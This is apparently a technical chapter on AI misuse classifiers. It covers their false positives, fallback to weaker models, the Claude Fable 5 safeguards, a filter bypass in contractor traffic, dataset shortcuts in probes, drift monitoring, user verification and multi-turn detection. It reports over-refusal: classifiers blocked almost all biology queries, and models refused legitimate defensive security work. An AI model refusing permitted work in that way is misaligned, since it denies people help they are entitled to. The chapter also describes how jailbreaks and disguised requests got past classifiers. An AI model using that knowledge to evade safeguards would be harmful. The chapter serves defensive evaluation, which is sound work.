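The figures for jailbreaks are based on few cases. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the production system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so luck could account for some of the difference. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found jailbreaks that got past the two-stage cascade on all the questions, though they needed considerable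 effort and automated tools.

All of these systems do more than filter prompts. The exchange classifiers assess the prompt first and continue assessing the exchange as the model responds, so they can stop a response partway through. An operator who checks only prompts should not expect the same results.

### What can follow a flag

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does with a flagged prompt. A refusal denies a legitimate user the whole answer, while a warning delays them only for a moment. Warnings suit people who have made a mistake, such as a programmer who has pasted a password into a prompt, but they will not stop someone who wants to delete a neighbour's files.

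Human reviewers can weigh circumstances that a classifier ignores, but they are slow. A reviewer who needs two minutes per prompt gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. A service that receives a million prompts a day would need about two reviewers if it flagged 0.05% of them, and more than forty if it flagged 1%. Few users would wait for the result, so review is more practical for deciding what to do about an account than whether to answer a prompt.

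A service can also pass a flagged prompt to a less capable model. Suppose refusing a legitimate prompt does 1 unit of harm, answering it with the weaker model does 0.1, and letting an undesirable prompt through does 99. The formula from the previous section then gives a threshold of 1% for refusals and about 0.1% for the weaker model. The filter can therefore flag far more prompts for the same total harm to legitimate users. The 0.1% threshold assumes that the weaker model gives no dangerous help. If it gives half as much as the stronger one, a correct flag prevents only half of the harm, and the threshold rises to about 0.2%.

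Other measures apply to the user. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals. These figures don't show that the other bans were right, and many wrongly banned users may never have appealed. Some flags lead to a report to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material. Of these, 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material, and most of the rest came from matching files against known material.

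Whatever the action, the software has to carry it out in time. During tests of the 2025 classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale use of a model's responses to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user was told. Anthropic also sold the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some of these safeguards removed, to a small group of approved customers.

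Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious. It said that they triggered a switch to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the production system, because a session can contain many prompts. If every session had 20 prompts, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of prompts.

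There are also large differences between subjects that the average doesn't show. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model. Fable 5 later answered the same question normally.

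Independent tests suggest how this affected scientists. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. The classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions. Passing work to the older model lowered scores less. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% for those passed to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over the tasks, about 15% of them went to the older model.

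Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers to requests for help in developing rival language models, without telling the user. Understanding AI reports that critics objected because nobody could then trust the model's answers or measure its ability properly, and Anthropic replaced the plan within two days with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A hidden downgrade gives an attacker less to learn from, but a legitimate user who gets a bad answer has no reason to complain, so the operator never hears of the false alarm.

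Developers who reached Fable 5 through its programming interface had to arrange the switch themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that every request must include the setting, because a flagged request without it is refused. They add that resending the same request doesn't help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Even with the setting, a false alarm can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later requests in the same conversation that include the setting go straight to the older model for about an hour. This avoids the cost of repeated refusals, but a user who asks one innocent question about proteins may also get the older model's answers to unrelated questions.

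The same documentation lists the categories that the classifiers now report, and whether Anthropic charges for a request it refuses before producing any output:

| Category | What it covers | Charged |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | malware, exploits and other cyber harm | no |
| bio | dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | yes |
| frontier_llm | help with developing competing AI models | yes |
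| reasoning_extraction | requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | yes |
| general_harms | other parts of the usage policy | no |

Anthropic did not charge for any of these refusals at launch. By September 2026 it had begun charging in three categories, to discourage large-scale attacks on the classifiers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 refused attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000. A legitimate user whose request is refused also pays, though only one cent for a prompt of that length. Anthropic says it charges in categories where it measures few false positives. Such a category can still have low precision if it has few flags and most of them are wrong.

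In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which was Opus 5 at the time of the change, even when the person asking is developing a medicine. Anthropic intends these switches, so they don't count as false positives under its policy. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report how many such requests the classifier misses.

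Cybersecurity classifiers improved less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. It also quoted the founder of a request-routing company whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Better classifiers do not necessarily flag fewer prompts, because a missed prompt can do more harm when the model is more capable. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater hacking ability. Its classifiers raised fewer false alarms than those of Fable 5 at launch but still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe on Opus 5 that reads the activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second stage, as in the production system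 of Cunningham and colleagues.

In June, Anthropic accepted crude classifiers in order to release a model early. By November, it had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The quoted passage doesn't specify whether they missed too many dangerous requests or flagged too many harmless ones.

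### Traffic that never reaches the filter

The rates given so far cover only prompts that a filter reads. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its traffic had bypassed the biology classifiers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected the platforms on which contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped someone seeking a biological weapon.

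The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms in that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. A flag does not prove that the author of any of these 62 meant harm, and the review may have missed other high-risk transcripts.

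Coverage limits recall just as the first stage of a cascade does. If a filter catches 95% of the undesirable prompts it reads, but 10% of all undesirable prompts arrive by a route it doesn't check, it catches only 85.5% of the total. A test on the covered traffic would still show 95%. The loss is larger if attackers know about the unchecked route, because they can send everything through it. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

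A software fault that lets prompts through is harder to notice than one that blocks them. A developer who forgets the setting for a weaker model gets refusals and soon notices. The contractors' setting let everything through and left no record, so nobody had a reason to look. An operator can detect this kind of fault by comparing, for each route, the number of prompts the model answers with the number of verdicts the filter issues. If there are more answers than verdicts, some prompts are bypassing the filter.

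## Why accuracy falls on prompts from new sources

Suppose an operator trains a classifier on 1,000 undesirable prompts from a website that collects jailbreaks and 1,000 acceptable ones from a company's office email. Every email begins with a subject line and no jailbreak does, so a classifier that checks only for a subject line labels every training prompt correctly, and every test prompt too if the test prompts come from the same two sources. In live use it flags (a), (b) and (c), because none of them is an email, and passes an email that asks for the script in (a). If one in ten acceptable live prompts is an email, the false positive rate is 90%.

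The subject line is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. Shortcuts can stay hidden until there is a distribution shift, which is any difference between the prompts a classifier learned from and those it later receives. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that their classifier at OpenAI gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

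### Training on one harmful and one harmless collection

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes in almost this way, each on one harmful and one harmless collection. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same two collections. On AdvBench, which these probes were not trained on, they detected 0.4% to 43% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the training collection.

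The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, (a) would become a request for a script that backs up the neighbour's files. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions of two collections, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of the requests in a collection more than their purpose.

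### Leaving out one dataset at a time

More varied training data helps, but accuracy still falls considerably on prompts from new sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the results of software tools. Fomin merged two password datasets because they share a system prompt, which left 17 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can often get the label right just by recognising the dataset.

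The main classifier is a logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the usual test, cross-validation, the researcher pools all the datasets before splitting the prompts, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as the Enron collection of office emails.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16 datasets.
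3. Score every Enron email with this probe.
4. Return the emails to the pool and repeat with the next dataset, until each has served as the test set once.
5. Calculate the AUC from all the scores together.

On Llama, the AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912. If one picks a malicious and a harmless prompt at random, the chance that the harmless one scores higher rises from 0.4% to about 9%. The gap appeared in all four models:

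| Model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the range of the gap as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9.

Step 5 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one need not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold varied from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so part of the drop in AUC may come from mismatched scales. That cannot be all of it, because accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell on each of the six datasets that have their own official test prompts:

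| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy, rest of dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron row shows the reverse of the opening example. A probe flags 0.8% of Enron emails if it was trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% if it was not. Without Enron, much of the email in the training data comes from two collections of attacks hidden in emails, so the probe may well learn to flag email in general. An operator whose training data includes plenty of harmless email would not have this problem, so 17.4% is too high an estimate for them.

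On five datasets with substantial numbers of both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average than in cross-validation, so datasets with only one label do not explain the whole gap either.

Fomin tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench, as did Wang, Wei and colleagues. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained on a single harmful collection caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench requests, depending on the collection. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 91%. The methods differ in other ways, but the variety of sources probably accounts for much of the improvement. That variety helped far less on HarmBench, where Fomin's probe caught only 43% of requests. Recall with one protected model is also a poor predictor of recall with another. On a dataset of instructions hidden in tool results, recall was 98.9% with Llama and zero with the smallest Qwen model.

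### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features, retrained it with each dataset left out in turn, and compared the weights:

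rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's worst-case retention, rⱼ, is the smallest fraction of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out. If a weight of 2.0 becomes 1.9, 1.8 or 0.2 depending on which of three datasets is left out, the retention is 0.1, and nearly all of the feature's weight depends on one dataset.

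Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so anyone who checked only that ratio would have thought they were good warning signs.

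A feature can have low retention and still be related to harm. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects this attack will lose its weight when that dataset is missing.

A separate classifier used the same features to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The information needed for shortcuts is therefore easy to find in the activations. It is less clear whether shortcuts cause the drop in accuracy, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on datasets with both labels changed only from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other features carry much the same information.

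Nor did seven standard remedies close it. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy on left-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
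| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of emails with hidden instructions but lowered it by 34 on attacks hidden in tool results. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, so a developer cannot simply delete it. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, and a better version of one of them might improve accuracy more.

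### Comparison with guard models

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with three other filters, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the other filter's false positive rate. The probe's results are for left-out datasets, and the last four columns give recall:

| False positive rate | Filter | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
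| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B, asked for a verdict | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probe beats Llama Guard 3 on everything except plain harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to detect. It beats Prompt Guard 2 only on those requests, which Prompt Guard isn't meant to flag. According to the paper's summary, the probe beats all three models on hidden instructions, but in the table it doesn't beat Prompt Guard 2. The general-purpose Llama model's results depend on how Fomin worded its instructions. In a smaller test with other wordings, its recall on hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate reached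 18.9%.

Prompt Guard may have scored 100% on password extraction by relying on a shortcut. Every prompt in that category includes the same system prompt about a secret password, so a filter that reacts to this text would flag them all, whatever the user wrote.

These figures come from public datasets, so they don't predict accuracy on a particular service's traffic. The test also doesn't include attackers who study the filter and adapt to it. Leaving out only one dataset can make the test too easy if a similar one stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, recall on harmful requests was 71%. It fell to 45% when both were left out.

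### Shortcuts in word weights

A classifier that weights words can learn the same shortcuts as a probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on word sequences from the same collections they used for their probes, and most of these classifiers were also more than 95% accurate on new prompts from those collections. That accuracy may not carry over to prompts from other sources. MoJE, for example, failed on collections it had not trained on.

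Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, inspected the weights of a similar classifier, which uses TF-IDF and logistic regression to detect successful jailbreaks from models' outputs rather than from prompts. None of the 50 features that counted most towards "successful" referred to harm. About a third were procedural phrases such as "start by" and "here are". Another feature with a large weight, "url_0", was apparently an artifact of data preparation.

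The classifier flagged polite refusals that also listed places to get help. Most successful jailbreaks, meanwhile, contained few of the cues it relied on. On one model, only 3 of 16 contained any of four typical procedural phrases. A detector trained on one small Qwen model reached an AUC of 0.95 on a larger Qwen model but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, on Google's Gemma.

The drop in accuracy may come partly from the labels. Luo and Gowda used automatic rules to decide which outputs counted as successful, and one rule checked for harmful or instruction-like text. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat "here are" as an indicator just by reproducing that rule.

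An operator of an indicator filter can at least see such a weight. Anyone who finds "url_0" near the top of the list will know that something is wrong, but "Here are" is easier to overlook, and nobody will read all thirty thousand weights of a filter like MoJE. The retention formula can help because it works for any weighted sum. The operator can retrain the filter without each source in turn and look first at the indicators whose weights fall sharply. A named indicator, unlike a feature of a sparse autoencoder, needs no interpretation, so a person can decide whether it belongs in the policy. A hand-written rule isn't trained on data, but it can still reflect its author's assumption that attacks will look like the ones seen so far.

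When a classifier's weights aren't readable, an operator can test it by changing the text and scoring it again. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed words typical of attacks from 113 harmless prompts. The share that Prompt Guard 2 flagged fell from 11.5% to 1.7%, and the share that ProtectAI's detector flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Deepset's detector flagged about 87% either way, so these words were not the main cause of its false positives. Markov and colleagues automated a similar check by deleting pieces of each training text for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. About 97% of what remained was unsafe, and the rest showed, among other things, that full stops were affecting the scores.

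### Testing with new sources

An operator who trains a filter should keep at least one whole source of undesirable prompts and one of acceptable prompts out of training. Holding out only a type of attack is not enough. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector on attack families missing from its training data and reports an average recall of 99.98% with no false positives. But the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from one pool, so the detector could score well by recognising prompts from that pool.

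Operators often don't know what data a ready-made guard was trained on, so newly written prompts are the safest test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guards' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% accuracy on the public prompts to 24.1% on the new ones, while one of IBM's Granite guards lost only 6.5 percentage points. The new prompts used professional framings, which may have made them harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

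### Sampling live traffic and retraining

The most relevant source is the service's own traffic. Markov and colleagues first trained their classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on OpenAI's live traffic. They measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. For self-harm, the area was 0.06. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised it only to 0.09, but also adding 60,000 labelled samples of live traffic raised it to 0.62.

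Undesirable prompts are too rare to collect by random sampling alone. If 1 in 10,000 is undesirable, people would have to label about 10,000 to find one. Markov and colleagues therefore combined a random sample with texts that scored above a threshold and texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts selected this way were undesirable, compared with 3.4% in a purely random sample. The random sample is still necessary because only it can include undesirable prompts that the classifier confidently scores low.

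Adding training examples can also teach a classifier new shortcuts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that 24 added examples raised accuracy from 80.6% to 97.6% on attacks with unusual text structures and the harmless prompts tested alongside them. But the training data had no harmless prompts with such structures, so the classifier learned to associate the structures with attacks. As with paired near misses, the remedy is to add harmless prompts with the same structures.

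Even a good filter becomes outdated as attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, cut the average share missed from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label every prompt.

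That result depends on having enough human labels at the start and on attacks changing gradually. When only the first week had human labels, the self-trained detector missed slightly more jailbreaks than one that was never retrained (2.5% against 2.0%, at a false positive rate of 1%). It also caught only 9% and 12% of two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data. Every attack the detector misses enters the next training set as a harmless example, so self-training can reinforce the detector's mistakes.

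The very low error rates may also be partly due to a shortcut. All the harmless prompts came from WildChat, while nearly all the jailbreaks came from other collections.

### Watching for drift

Drift is distribution shift that happens gradually while a filter is in use. An operator can watch for it by counting some event, such as verdicts the filter is unsure about, and raising an alarm when the event becomes more frequent. A common method is the cumulative sum:

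Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event occurs at prompt t and 0 otherwise, and k is slightly above the event's normal rate. The alarm goes off when S reaches a set limit. If 2% of verdicts are normally doubtful and k is 0.03, S stays near zero. If the doubtful share rises to 5%, S grows by 0.02 per prompt on average, so an alarm with a limit of 10 goes off after about 500 prompts.

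Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used this method with a probe that estimates from Llama Guard 3's activations whether each verdict is wrong. The guard read prompts together with responses. When they gradually mixed a new category of harm into recorded traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but it also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without new material. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the guard's scores, detected all 100 changes slightly later and gave no false alarms.

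After each alarm, people labelled new samples and the researchers retrained the probe. This restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. In the other 21, the next step would have been to fine-tune the guard itself, which takes more work. The researchers tried fine-tuning only once.

However, by the time of the median alarm, the new material already made up 11.5% of traffic. A monitor like this would probably not detect a hundredfold increase in undesirable prompts from 0.01% to 1% of traffic.

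Overall figures can also miss a change in one kind of harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a test on online comments in which signals of attacks on identity groups shifted, but the monitor for the whole dataset gave no alarm. An operator can reduce this risk by monitoring each category of the policy separately, but this causes more false alarms.

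## What the prompt alone cannot show

If a filter flags (c) because it contains the word "deleted", better training examples could correct the mistake, since the prompt makes clear that the user wants an explanation. But if the laptop in (b) is stolen, the filter still passes the prompt because the user wrote "my laptop", and no amount of training would enable it to determine who owns it.

We can separate the two kinds of error by asking whether a careful expert could judge the prompt correctly from its text alone, given as much time as needed. If so, a better filter might too. Otherwise, the filter needs information from outside the prompt.

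### The same words from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user could be a programmer who wants to repair them or an intruder who wants to exploit them. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine developers need to know this, but the answer could also help someone with harmful aims.

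Suppose 1,000 people send exactly this question and 20 of them intend harm. A filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish the 20 from the rest. Passing every prompt would make it 98% accurate but catch none of the 20, while blocking every prompt would catch them all but also refuse 980 legitimate users. Flagging half of the prompts at random would give a recall of about 50% and a false positive rate of about 50%.

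More generally, let P(x) be the share of all prompts that consist of text x, and q(x) the share of those that break the policy. No filter that reads only the text can be more accurate than this:

highest accuracy = Σ P(x) × max(q(x), 1 − q(x))

When few senders intend harm, this ceiling is close to 100%, but the effect on recall is more serious. If 30 of every 100 undesirable prompts have the same wording as legitimate ones, a filter that refuses none of those legitimate prompts cannot have a recall above 70%. Long prompts are rarely identical, but the same limit applies when the differences in wording are unrelated to intent.

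An operator can remove the ceiling by writing a policy that doesn't mention intent. If the policy forbids all questions about virology, a filter can in principle enforce it perfectly. The vaccine developer still gets no answer, but the refusal no longer counts as a false positive. A filter can therefore have a low false positive rate and still refuse many people with good reasons to ask.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse to help with legitimate security work. Their 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those for analysing malicious software, but none for reading system logs,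 a task that involves few of the words attackers use.

The models themselves made these refusals, without a separate filter, but the same overlap in vocabulary affects filters too. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of prompts contained such words, so the two groups may also have involved different tasks.

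The models refused 21.8% of prompts with a statement that the work was authorised and 11.6% of those without one. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the first group to remove the statement, the rate fell to 13.7%. The tasks stayed the same, so the statement itself apparently caused some of the refusals.

Better training could probably prevent many of these refusals, but it could not make the statement trustworthy. A claim of authorisation lowers the odds of harm only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do:

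new odds of harm = old odds × P(claim | harmful) / P(claim | legitimate)

If 5% of legitimate users and 10% of attackers claim authorisation, the claim doubles the odds that a user is an attacker. If a filter treats the claim as reassuring, attackers have a reason to make it more often, and it becomes stronger evidence of an attack.

### Checking who is asking

Verifying users can give an operator more reliable information than the prompt alone. Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and setting an access requirement for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing might require proof of identity, and a question about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would still have to identify the category, but it would no longer have to infer the user's purpose.

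To see the effect, suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people who asked about viral proteins have verified accounts, and that only one of the 20 with harmful aims is among them. Suppose also that answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, which puts the threshold for blocking at a 1% probability of harm:

| Users | Number | Intend harm | Probability of harm | Decision |
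|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | answer |
| Unverified | 400 | 19 | 4.75% | refuse |
| All, if the filter sees only the text | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | refuse |

With verification, the service refuses 381 legitimate users instead of 980 and answers one harmful request. If each wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of loss and the harmful answer as 99, the total loss falls from 980 to 381 + 99 = 480, even though the classifier is no better at classifying text.

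Wybitul argues that offering verification for requests a service would otherwise refuse can only help legitimate users, because anyone who declines it is no worse off than before. Verification becomes a burden when a service requires it for questions it used to answer without it. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than two dollars per user. But verification links people's names to their questions, and researchers in some countries may be unable to get the required certificate. The proposed framework has not been tested.

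AI companies have since begun to use verification for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced a pilot programme in February 2026, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the programme's expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The safeguards interrupt approved users less often, and those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI may restrict access where it cannot see how customers use the model, for instance under agreements not to retain their data. Its announcements include no figures on misuse by verified users, so it is hard to tell how well the checks work.

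Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for security professionals in October, with classifiers that block less. The company acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Defenders outside the programme therefore have much of their legitimate work blocked because their prompts could also have come from attackers.

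### Harm that appears only in the response or over time

A prompt may look harmless but lead to a harmful response. A user can also spread a harmful request over several turns, none of which would justify a refusal by itself. In both cases, a prompt filter may classify each prompt correctly and still miss the harm.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether it helps to judge the whole exchange. They compared a single exchange classifier with the older design, which checks prompts and responses separately. Both systems had the same 0.1% target on WildChat, and people then tried to get dangerous information past them:

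| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious jailbreaks | 13 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time needed to find these | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per query, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about one time in four by chance. The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

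Some of the improvement may also come from using a larger model to read the responses. The older system checked responses with a smaller model, whereas the exchange classifier used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for the whole exchange. The larger model is also why the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, an increase that the later cascades removed.

Disguising a request or its response can also make the response less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

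When a request develops over several turns, a filter can keep a running total. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, trained a small network to estimate a risk score r at each turn from the activations of the protected model. They combined the scores with the cumulative sum, the method also used to detect drift:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln(rₜ / (1 − rₜ)) − κ)

Here κ is the average logarithm in harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and the alarm goes off when G reaches 4. If the risk is 12% at every turn, the logarithm is about −2, so G rises by 1 per turn and the alarm goes off on the fourth turn. A filter that judged each turn separately with a threshold of 50% would never flag this conversation.

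If the total is high but still below the limit, SafeDream also simulates eight possible continuations of the conversation with typical attack messages and eight with harmless ones, each three turns long. It raises an early alarm if the difference in risk between the two groups is large.

On the main test collection, SafeDream had an AUC of 0.908, while five guards that classified each turn separately had AUCs between 0.650 and 0.818. SafeDream's alarm came on average 1.1 turns before the model first gave a harmful response, while the other guards' alarms came slightly too late on average. However, SafeDream was trained on conversations from the same collection, which may have given it an advantage. Yan and colleagues also tested it with only one protected model, with seven billion parameters.

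SafeDream also flagged 7.9% of the harmless conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were an attack, only about 0.13% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every attack. At that rate, an operator could use an alarm to trigger a closer check, but could hardly use it to end conversations.

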